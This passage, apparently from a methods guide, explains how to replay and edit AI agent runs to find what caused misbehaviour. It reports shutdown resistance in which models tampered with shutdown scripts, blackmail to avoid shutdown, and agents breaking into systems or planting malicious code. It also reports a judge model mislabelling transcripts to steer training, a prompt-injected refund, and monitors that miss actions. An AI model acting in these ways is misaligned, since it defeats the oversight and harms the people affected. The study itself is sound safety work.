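2. Choose a branch point after the agent read the page and before it began the article. If the branch point is too early, few replays will reach the decision at all. If it is too late, the agent will already have a plan. When nobody knows where the agent made its decision, finding that step is a search problem of its own.
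3. Make one edit. Here, the investigator removes the accusation from the saved page and leaves everything else in place.
4. Prepare a neutral edit as a control, for example by removing an equally long remark about the weather. This shows how much of any change comes from disturbing the text at all.
5. Run the unedited, neutral and edited versions many times each, during the same period and in shuffled order.
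6. Grade the outputs against a definition written in advance, such as "publishes a claim that the volunteer faked records," without letting the grader see which version produced each output.
7. Compare the rates.

People often skip the neutral edit, and this can lead them to the wrong conclusion. In September 2026, Anthropic published replays of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one set, the model backed off in 5.5% of unedited replays and in 14% of replays where researchers had added a neutral statement to its reasoning. A researcher who had added only a meaningful statement and seen 14% might have wrongly attributed the increase to what the statement said.

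### What thirty replays can show

Say the agent accuses the volunteer in 18 of 30 unedited replays and in 6 of 30 after the edit. The rates are 0.60 and 0.20, and the difference is 0.40. With $n$ replays in each group, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}$$

The square root is 0.115, so the interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.63. The accusation on the page very probably had an effect, but that effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

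This comparison doesn't yet include the neutral edit. If the agent accuses the volunteer in 17 of 30 neutral replays, the difference in accusation rate between the neutral and real edits is 0.37, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.59, which still supports the hypothesis. If it does so in only 8 of 30, the difference shrinks to 0.07, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.28. Most of the apparent effect could then come from editing the page at all, regardless of what the edit removed.

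An investigator who tries twenty edits that have no effect should expect about one of them to look significant at this level, so it's worth rerunning a promising edit with fresh samples before reporting it.

If a stronger edit yields no accusations in 30 replays, the true rate could still be near 10%. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no accusations is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.095. In general, $n$ replays without an accusation rule out rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

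Small experiments are nearly useless for studying rare behavior. If an agent publishes an attack after 2% of rejections, there is a 55% chance that 30 replays will contain no attack. An investigator needs 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, and about 3,000 replays without an attack to rule out rates above 0.1%. Detecting that an edit halves the rate from 2% to 1% takes roughly 2,300 replays of each version, by the same formula that gave the number of queries needed to tell two models apart.

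Branching later in the run reduces the number of replays needed. An attack may follow only 2% of rejections but 60% of the moments when the agent has just opened its blog editor, so 30 replays from there can be enough to detect a large effect. However, those replays can't show why the agent opened the editor.

The thirty replays also share one history, so they describe one moment in one run. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own follow-up questions, where drawing more answers at the same steps would have added little precision because those answers were highly correlated. If an investigator takes $m$ replays from each branch point and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes from the same one, then $N$ replays are worth about this many independent ones:

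$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 300 replays come from ten branch points, and replays from the same branch point have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent replays is about 19. Ten more branch points from other runs would support a claim about the agent in general better than a thousand more replays from the original ten.

### One step or many

A single-step replay stops after the model's next action. It doesn't require tool results, so an investigator can easily collect hundreds of replays. This works for decisions that take one step, such as whether to call the publishing tool, but it misses cases where an agent first reads another page and publishes ten steps later. A multi-step replay lets the agent continue, but the investigator then needs a way to supply tool results.

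Recorded tool results are authentic, but they cover only the calls the original agent made. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each result under the tool's name and exact arguments, so a replayed agent that makes the same call gets the same result. If the edit leads the agent to make a new call, there is no stored result to return, and *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that the experiment needs an explicit rule for such calls. Discarding those replays would be a bad rule, because an edit that changes the agent's behavior is likely to produce more of them than an edit that doesn't.

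Recorded results work better when a task follows a fixed plan. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes feeding the tool results from a past investigation to a new model or prompt, then comparing the new inferences and verdict with the original ones.

The alternative is to have another language model write the tool results. The UK AI Security Institute did this after one of its tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulator had no internet access and based its replies on the original transcripts, and that the agent could continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator can answer any call, but it can also invent a page that no real site would serve. It may also respond differently to edited and unedited runs,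 in which case the investigator has changed both the edited item and the simulator's behavior. A sensible compromise is to use the recorded result when a call matches and simulate only the rest.

Rates from single-step replays don't translate directly into rates for whole runs. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of attacking at each of 20 steps. If the steps are independent, 64% of runs will contain an attack. If the same 5% of runs account for all the attacks, only 5% of runs will contain one. Anthropic faced a similar problem with the model that backed off in 5.5% of replays, each up to ten actions long. The researchers could not say whether the model would eventually have stopped in most runs or continued indefinitely in nearly all of them.

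### New draws or the same draws

Resampling shows how often the agent would accuse the volunteer if it started again from the branch point. It doesn't show what the agent would have done in the original run if the forum page had been different. Following Pearl, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) calls the first an intervention and the second a counterfactual. A strict counterfactual has to reuse the random draws from the original run.

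Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a construction called Gumbel-max. At step $i$, the model gives each possible token $t$ a probability $d_{i,t}$. The software draws a separate noise value $u_{i,t}$ for each token from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. It adds the noise to the logarithm of the probability and picks the token with the highest total:

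$$t_i=\arg\max_t\ \{\log d_{i,t}+u_{i,t}\}$$

Over many draws, this method picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Because it separates the noise from the probabilities, the software can compute new probabilities after an edit and add the old noise to them. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random generator at every step so they can regenerate the noise later. Reusing one overall seed isn't enough, because an edit that changes the length of the input misaligns the draws with the text.

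In the paper's example, a model says its favorite color is blue and adds that blue is the color of the sea. If you change "blue" to "purple" and resample the rest with new random noise, the model thanks the user for asking. If you make the same change but reuse the original noise, the model says that purple is the color of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original answer.

We can treat the bird agent's decision as a choice between two tokens, "accuse" and "thank." Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 with the original page, and 0.2 and 0.8 after the edit. If the original noise was 0.5 for "accuse" and 0.2 for "thank," the totals (log probability plus noise) were −0.01 and −0.72, so the agent accused the volunteer. With the same noise, the totals after the edit would be −1.11 and −0.02, and the agent would have thanked her. But if the noise for "accuse" had been 1.9, its total after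 the edit would be 0.29, and the agent would have accused her with either page.

Under Gumbel-max, the edit would have prevented exactly two thirds of the agent's accusations against her. With two options, every draw that produces an accusation at a probability of 0.2 also produces one at 0.6, so a third of the accusations ($0.2/0.6$) would have happened anyway. From the two rates alone, the probability that the page caused a given accusation could be anywhere from 67% to 100%, and Gumbel-max gives the lowest value in that range.

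Other sampling methods match both rates but give different answers. If the draws after the edit were independent of the original ones, the edit would prevent 80% of the accusations. With a sampler designed so that no single draw leads to an accusation with both pages, the edit would prevent all of them. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from observed outputs which sampler is right. They prefer Gumbel-max because it is stable, meaning that it won't switch away from the original token unless the edit raised another token's odds relative to the original's. Stability is attractive, but Gumbel-max describes what happened only if the agent's software sampled that way. Common settings that restrict the choice to the most likely tokens can also break the stability guarantee.

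If nobody saved the noise, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* can infer values that fit the observed text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that conditioning on the observed text always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that occurred. In the bird example, replaying after the edit produces an accusation 20% of the time with fresh noise and 33% of the time with inferred noise. That increase seems reasonable for a single decision but is harder to defend over a long article, where the hundredth word may belong to a different sentence after the edit.

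Resampling is enough for most investigations. An operator deciding whether to filter forum pages needs to know how much the filter would lower the rate of attacks, and the random draws in the original run don't affect that. Keeping those draws matters when someone asks whether a particular cause produced a particular harm, as the volunteer might in court. It matters less as the effect gets larger, because if an edit reduces the true rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, every way of sampling gives almost the same answer.

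### How replays go wrong

An edit to a model's reasoning may have little effect because the model would never have written it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models barely changed the blackmail rate. They then resampled from the same point until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

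In the text right after the insertion, though, handwritten sentences changed the plan about as often as resampled ones (65% and 67% of cases). So an investigator has to follow the run to its outcome rather than judge an edit by the model's immediate reaction. Plausibility may not be the only reason resampled sentences had a larger effect, since a sentence the model wrote itself may also contain extra content that discourages blackmail.

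Deleting a thought can also fail because the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, running 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, but planning statements were more persistent. If a researcher deletes a plan once and the blackmail continues, the run may still have contained the plan.

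Models can also notice when someone has inserted text into their earlier output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted models' stable preferences on trivial questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. When asked whether its earlier words were its own, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its genuine text. It often returned to its usual answer without flagging the insertion, so asking a model whether it noticed an edit is a poor test of whether the edit affected it.

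The researchers' software had added hidden formatting tags to saved GPT-5.2 messages when it reloaded them, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Unedited and neutral replays should therefore go through the same saving and loading software as the edited ones.

To edit long runs, Järviniemi and colleagues had the agent's history compacted into a summary just before a key event, then changed facts in the summary as if the agent had learned them earlier. Such text is normal input for a model that works from summaries. But compaction alone can change a model's behavior. After one compaction in an Anthropic transcript, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world harm rose from near zero to about 40%. The fair comparison for an edited summary is therefore an unedited summary, not the full history.

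An agent's earlier actions can commit it to a course before the replay begins. Anthropic warns that misbehavior in its replays may partly be a continuation of harmful conduct already in the transcript. In one test, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. So if an edit at a late branch point changes nothing, it may just have come too late. It helps to try several branch points or to simulate the whole task from the start, although a full simulation no longer reproduces the original event.

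The later NovaFabric paper treats rerunning a prompt next month as a new experiment, because providers' models change over time. An investigator should never compare edited replays made today with unedited ones made months ago. If the original model is no longer available, its successor can continue the transcript, but the transcript will present another model's actions as the successor's own. Anthropic gives this as a reason not to treat such replays as reliable forecasts of the newer model's behavior.

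The grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If it catches 80% of real accusations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless articles, true rates of 0.60 and 0.20 will appear as 0.52 and 0.24, shrinking the difference from 0.40 to 0.28. The comparison still shows which group has the higher rate as long as the grader makes the same errors in both groups, which is why Anthropic trusts its comparisons more than its absolute rates. An edit that changes the grader's error rates can make the comparison misleading. For instance, an edit that leads the agent to justify itself at greater length may also make the grader less likely to flag it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Changing the grader halfway through an experiment causes similar problems. It is safest to grade every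 output with one fixed version, hide the model's reasoning when measuring only what it did, and check a sample from each group by hand.

Finally, a model may recognize the replay as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results for this reason. In a separate set of simulated tasks, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The direction of the error is hard to predict, because a model that treats its targets as fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects it is being tested may behave better.

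Discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion doesn't fully solve this, because a model can be suspicious without saying so. It can also bias the comparison. If the edit makes the scene less believable, more runs are discarded from the edited group than from the unedited one, and the remaining runs are no longer comparable. Investigators can instead report how often each version aroused suspicion, and treat a large gap as a sign that the edit changed more than they intended.

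## Locating the step where a run went wrong

To replay a run, an investigator has to choose a step to branch from, and in a run of a hundred steps the right one may not be obvious. The step that does the harm is often a routine consequence of an earlier one. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. An investigator who branches at the tool call will see a refund in almost every replay, even after deleting the planted instruction, because the agent's decision is still in the context.

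### Redrawing one step at a time

The paper's method is to redraw each step in turn. For step $k$, the software keeps all the earlier actions as recorded, has the same model choose action $k$ again from the same context, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times, and a scoring function supplied by the investigator grades each outcome from 0 to 1. If outcomes are simply good or bad and the recorded run ended badly, the effect of the step is:

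$$\text{effect}_k = 1 - P(\text{bad} \mid \text{redraw step } k)$$

The software also calculates a confidence interval for each effect.

Suppose that a fresh decision leads to a refund 60% of the time, and that the agent always does what it has decided. Redrawing the decision then prevents the refund in 40% of replays, while redrawing the later tool call or confirmation changes nothing. But redrawing the harmless order lookup earlier in the run also prevents the refund in 40% of replays, because the agent then makes its decision afresh. Since the lookup and the decision have effects of the same size, the paper picks the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. It calls this step, which here is the decision, the point of commitment.

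This shows where the agent made the decision, but not why. The software offers four other interventions that can help: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history (here, by deleting the planted instruction), and switching to another model from that step onward.

The author tested the method on small artificial models with built-in causes. In a three-step model where the middle step determined the outcome, the method picked that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Redrawing one step at a time overstated their total effect, since correcting either step prevented the failure. A second estimator, which splits credit using Shapley values, gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step about zero. The total was 0.909, against a correct value of 0.91. So the calculations work on models with known causes, but the paper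 has no comparable test on real agent failures.

The step that the commitment rule picks also depends on the number of replays. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of backing out each time it redraws the tool call. Thirty replays would probably show one reversal or none, and the rule would pick the decision. A thousand would show about twenty, and the rule would pick the tool call. It would help to decide on the smallest effect worth counting before running the replays.

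### Asking a model to read the trace

Asking a language model to read the trace and name the step that caused the failure takes much less compute. The best-known test of this approach is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Its human annotators marked the earliest step at which replacing a wrong action with a correct one would have led to success. *RAFFLES* (2025), which has Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly review its own assessments, named the exact step in 51.59% of the benchmark's algorithmically generated runs and 27.59% of its hand-crafted ones. *Causal Agent Replay* cites an older best accuracy of about 14%, which is now out of date.

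Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with a known cause, so it doesn't have to rely on annotators. Its software replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the cases where the error turns success into failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs. However, injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the benchmark's eight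 text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the injected error. A judge could find the step by noticing the missing reasoning, without understanding why the run failed.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked whether the steps that judges blame actually reduce an agent's chance of success. They had an agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 software repair tasks, and studied 47 failed runs from tasks it sometimes solved. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and recorded how often it went on to succeed:

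$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps, and a step did damage if $V$ fell at that step. Four OpenAI models, used as judges, read the same traces and identified the first mistake in each. $V$ did not fall at 64 of the 95 judge-identified steps that the researchers tested. Only 7 of the judges' 162 labels matched the step where $V$ fell most. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator rarely did that, but $V$ did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-labeled steps tested.

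With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the comparison can easily miss a real fall of ten percentage points, so some of the 64 steps may have done slight damage, but few can have done much. The exact match rate is less informative, because in simulations the researchers' own procedure identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time.

Judges miss the step where a run went wrong partly because it often looks harmless. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none in 32. Judges tended to mark a later step, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it. The largest fall in success rate typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code.

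A judge's guess could still help investigators choose where to start replaying. Shen and colleagues simulated this too, but trying the guess first only reduced the average number of restarts per run from 276 to 255, and it did not improve accuracy.

### Repairing the suspected step

Another approach tests the judge's answer by repairing the suspected step and checking whether the run then succeeds. Ma and colleagues' DoVer does this for teams in which one agent coordinates the others. A language model divides the trace wherever the team made a new plan, then proposes a faulty step in each part. DoVer rewrites the coordinator's plan or its instruction to another agent at that step, then resumes the run from there three times.

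The criteria distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a repair that the agents didn't carry out. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two replays but make little or no progress. On web research tasks, 49 of 234 repairs validated the diagnosis, 16 partly validated it, 46 refuted it and 123 were inconclusive.

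In one refuted case, DoVer concluded that the browsing agent couldn't find a file of train passenger numbers. It told the agent to open the file, but the agent had already done so, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and fixed the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. The missing tools had been part of the cause, but DoVer couldn't have shown this by editing messages.

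*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays a run with an added message designed to repair a suspected error. If the outcome changes, the method compares the two runs to revise the initial diagnosis of which step was at fault.

| Method | What it changes | Replays needed | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Agent Replay* | Redraws each action from an unchanged context | Many for every step | The built-in causes in two artificial models |
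| Restarts by Shen and colleagues | Nothing, apart from the random draws | About 331 per failed run | No fall in the chance of success at two thirds of the tested steps that judges blamed |
| DoVer, by Ma and colleagues | The coordinator's plan or instructions | Three per repair, or about 4 to 12 per failed run | Success in 18–49% of replays, depending on the tasks |
| REFLECT, by Lin and colleagues | Adds a message repairing the suspected error | At least one per suspected step | The most accurate localization on four benchmarks among methods using the same judging model |

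Targeted repairs take less work than measuring every step, but a successful repair is weaker evidence than it looks because the run may have succeeded by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, rerunning the whole task up to three times fixed 6.9% of 536 failures, while one targeted repair fixed 20.15%. *DoVer* compares its method with two self-correction methods, which fixed none of 26 failures. Replaying from the same step without the repair would be a better control.

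A good instruction can also rescue a run from an error elsewhere. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for effective interventions and acknowledges that these need not target the earliest cause. Ma and colleagues found that several repairs could each fix the same failure. Trying repairs until one works makes both problems worse. In *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), Feng, Miao and colleagues corrected false claims in an agent's answers to protein questions, and corrected different claims if the first attempt failed. Whenever the answer became right, they called the corrected claims the root cause. They repaired 65 of 141 failures this way, but each additional attempt gave the agent another chance to get the answer right by luck.

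### What a claim about an agent's history needs

Many explanations of an agent's failure blame something in its history, such as an early error or a misleading summary. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading finished traces can't support these explanations, because it can't separate causes from things that merely accompany failure. The paper calls for counterfactual replays, which restart the run from a frozen mid-run state and change only the history the agent sees.

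An attack route may account for most successful attacks only because it was used most often. ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, illustrates this problem. In 84.9% of the successful attacks analyzed, the malicious text had arrived in a response from a service instead of a local file, but the benchmark's designers had put it there in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio comparing the two routes was 1.15, with an interval of 0.63 to 2.02, so these data can't show whether either route is more dangerous.

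Their second experiment tested the replay software itself. They saved 24 mid-run states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then had a fixed script, rather than a language model, continue from each one. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically. But a restored copy behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the position of the random number generator that determined which calls failed, and saving it removed every difference.

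Restored copies can agree with each other and all be wrong in the same way, so an investigator should also compare them with the original run. It's unclear how much such mismatches matter for a real agent. The script kept retrying failed calls, so its final results never differed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard with two requirements:

1. A claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs repeated continuations from a frozen state with that item removed, replaced or attributed to a different source. A cheaper method is acceptable if researchers have validated it against such experiments on representative cases.
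2. The investigator must report how closely restored, unedited runs match the original. If the claim is about the exact path of a run, the paths must be identical. If it is about rates, the rates must agree within a margin fixed in advance.

Attributing a statement to a different source tests whether the agent responds to its content or its source. In one study, the rate at which a model explicitly corrected false claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when researchers moved identical claims between the model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory.

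Editing an agent's history doesn't change its environment. If the agent deleted a file by mistake, correcting its notes won't bring the file back, and the agent will continue in an environment that doesn't match them. Measuring the mistake's full effect requires branching the run from a point before the deletion.

The first requirement is reasonable for anyone who claims to have found a cause, but the second is harder to meet. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement for *Causal Agent Replay*, DoVer or REFLECT, and acknowledge that neither of their own experiments applies the standard. Exact matches may be impossible with hosted models, in which case investigators can only compare rates. After an incident, they also have only one original run, which nobody can resume, but they can still check the software on new runs of the same setup.

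### When no single step is decisive

The restarts by Shen and colleagues also show how the damage accumulates over a run. The loss at each step is the fall in the chance of success, and in a failed run the losses add up to the chance the agent had at the start:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t = V(h_0)$$

A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative loss. The researchers call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total fall in the agent's chances, and erosion otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion. Some of the erosion may reflect the shrinking number of steps available, since restarted agents had only the steps left from the original 100. But when the researchers gave the agent all 100 steps in ten runs, eight kept the same classification.

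The same thing could happen with harmful behavior. Suppose the bird-database agent's chance of publishing an accusation starts at 4% and rises by three percentage points at each of 32 steps, as it reads one hostile comment after another. Near the middle of the run, detecting the effect of a single step would take more than 4,300 replays from just before it and as many from just after it. With enough replays, the commitment rule would still pick the last step, and with thirty per step it would probably pick one a few steps earlier, even though neither contributed more than the rest.

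Redrawing step $t$ is the same experiment as restarting from $h_{t-1}$, so *Causal Agent Replay* and Shen and colleagues measure the same curve. They select different points on it, either the last step at which the outcome could still change or the largest single fall. These points are often close together in a cliff but can be far apart in erosion, where reporting the whole curve is more accurate than naming a step.

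Shen and colleagues recommend reporting the point of no return. At each point tested after it, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 15%. They identified one in all 47 runs, typically six steps after the largest fall in the chance of success. Knowing this point is useful even when the damage has no single source, because it shows how early someone would have had to intervene.

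Sometimes an agent fails because of something it didn't do. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looks for the first change an agent makes that makes the correct result impossible. If there is no such change, the paper classifies the failure as an omission and marks the point where the agent gave up. Marking that point is a convention, because an agent that never asks for approval before publishing, for example, could have asked at any earlier step.

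A run may also be likely to fail from the start, before the agent has taken a step. *Before the Fall* (2026) compares the chance of failure partway through a run with the chance at the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a later point where the risk was clearly higher, 5 were likely to fail from the start and 7 gave unstable results. When the risk is high at the start, searching the trace for a bad step helps little. The investigator has to vary what was in place before the run began, including the agent's instructions, environment and weights.

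## Testing the part played by the system prompt and the owner's instructions

The instructions are the easiest of a run's starting conditions to test, because an investigator can edit them without retraining a model or rebuilding a website. Prompt ablation means changing an instruction, rerunning the agent many times and measuring how much the rate of the behavior changes. Suppose the bird-database agent's owner had written "Answer every critic in public." An investigator could edit that line in five ways.

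| Edit | New text | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | Whether the behavior depends on having the line at all |
| Neutralize | "Answer every email in English." | Whether the content matters when length and position stay the same |
| Reverse | "Never answer a critic in public." | How far the line can move the behavior in either direction |
| Reword | "Respond openly to all criticism." | Whether the effect depends on the exact words |
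| Move | The same line at the end of the prompt | Whether the effect depends on position |

Deleting a line and replacing it can give different results, because a replacement adds content of its own, while after a deletion the model relies on its training and the remaining text. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, measured the difference for a single sentence. They had models judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's order, so the correct label was always "non-compliant." The sentence said that transcripts with this label would help train future models out of such behavior. With the sentence in place, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. This fell to 27.8% when the researchers deleted the sentence, and to 16.7% when they reversed it to say that the training would discourage "compliant" behavior.

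Deleting the sentence therefore changed the result by 58 percentage points, and reversing it changed the result by 69. The first figure shows what an operator would gain by removing the sentence. The reversed sentence gives the judge a motive to choose the correct label, so it isn't a neutral comparison.

After the deletion, the prompt still included a line identifying the judge as part of a training pipeline, so a model could infer what the labels were for. Removing that line as well lowered Claude Opus 4.7's error rate from 25.6% to 8.9%, but made no significant difference for the three other Claude models tested.

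An edit can also turn one unwanted behavior into another. When the researchers stated explicitly that any refusal counts as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But 75.6% of its answers had no valid label, mostly because the model declined to give one, so only about 18% were correct. An investigator who counted only wrong labels would have thought the new wording had nearly solved the problem.

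Editing one line at a time misses instructions that have the same effect as each other. If the bird agent's prompt also contains "Never let an accusation go unanswered," deleting either line may leave the attack rate at 60%, while deleting both cuts it to 5%. Testing every pair among 20 instructions takes 190 comparisons, so it's quicker to delete whole sections and then subdivide any section whose deletion changes the behavior. Adding lines back to a nearly empty prompt also helps. If a line has a large effect when added alone but none when removed from the full prompt, something else in the prompt probably has the same effect.

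### Requests, permissions and goals

An instruction can contribute to an attack without asking for one. "Write a post attacking any reviewer who rejects a record" requests an attack, while "Publish whatever you like without checking with me" permits one, and "Get every record accepted" sets a goal that an attack might serve. You can't always tell which kind of instruction a line is by reading the prompt. For example, "Don't stand down" in the persona file of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could be read in several ways.

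An investigator can remove the agent's other reasons to attack, such as a hostile forum page or a saved note that angry posts draw readers. The agent should then make few attacks if its instructions only permit them, but should continue if they request them. The investigator can also run the same prompt on several models. Most models will carry out a request that their training allows, but a permission should lead to attacks only from models that already have some tendency to attack in that situation. To test whether a goal led to the attacks, the investigator can change it to one that attacking would not help achieve, such as "Submit every record once," while leaving the permissions unchanged.

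### Grok's extremist posts

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting extremist replies to users on X. xAI said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies.

xAI said that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible text. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed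 the faulty prompt rather than the underlying model.

If xAI changed nothing else that night, the timing makes it likely that the old instructions triggered the posts. The ablations are weaker evidence than they could have been, because xAI did not report behavior rates, sample sizes or neutral edits in its statement, or whether each line had an effect on its own.

The model may also have been a cause. xAI described changes to the prompt, and varying only the prompt can't measure what the weights contribute. None of the three lines is an instruction to post extremist content, so that content must have come from somewhere else. Some of it probably came from users' posts, since Grok had an instruction to mirror their tone, and some may have come from the model's training. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions and posts to other companies' models. If those models had replied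 rudely but without extremism, Grok's weights would have been part of the explanation.

Fixing a problem through the prompt doesn't show that the prompt caused it. xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, searched for what Musk or the company had said. Willison quotes xAI as saying it had "tweaked the prompts" to mitigate this. But The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) also quotes the company: "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

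### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models easy math problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), it reported that several models tampered with the shutdown script so they could finish the problems. Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since the models couldn't complete their task if they allowed the shutdown. Palisade then tried clearer wordings, the strongest of which said that allowing shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction." These reduced the tampering, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the script.

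Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar environment for *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They argued that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. A participant in a one-week research program later repeated part of the work for BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*.

| Experiment | Model | Instruction about shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
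| Palisade | o3 | None | Tampered in 79 of 100 runs |
| Palisade | codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | Tampered in 47% of runs |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Complied at once in 7% of runs |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Advance warning and an instruction to comply | Complied at once in 84% |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shutdown comes before all other instructions | Complied at once in 100% |
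| BlueDot | o4-mini | Palisade's wording | Tampered in about 15% of runs |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | Rajamanoharan and Nanda's wording, adapted | Tampered in none of 100 runs |

Each Gemini figure comes from 1,000 runs, so a result of 100% means the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. With the clarified wording, o3 and o4-mini also never resisted in 500 runs. When the shutdown notice arrived only after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time, even with the original instructions. This is strong evidence that the conflict between the task and the shutdown causes most of the resistance in this environment.

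However, the Gemini figures overstate how much resistance the new wording removed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Submitting answers early or looking at a file counted as a failure, though Palisade would not have counted either as tampering. Gemini had also sometimes done nothing because it believed this was how to accept a shutdown, so their final prompt told it to keep requesting problems. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from runs in which the model was already trying to cooperate.

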